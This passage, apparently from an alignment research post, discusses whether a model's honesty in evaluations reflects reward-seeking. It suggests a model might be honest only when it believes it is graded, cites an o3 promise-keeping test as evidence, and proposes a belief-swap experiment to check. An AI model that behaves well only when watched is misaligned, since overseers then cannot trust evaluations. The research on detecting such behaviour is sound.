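A reward-seeking model could produce similar results. It would have learned that graders reward honesty, so it would be honest whenever it thought someone was grading it, which includes most evaluations. The promise-keeping test on o3 shows that this can happen. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their trained model also held up better against hostile prompts and against later training on unsafe medical answers, but they say the sources of this resistance need more study. Researchers could test whether the model's honesty depends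 on its beliefs about what graders reward by giving copies of it opposite beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did.
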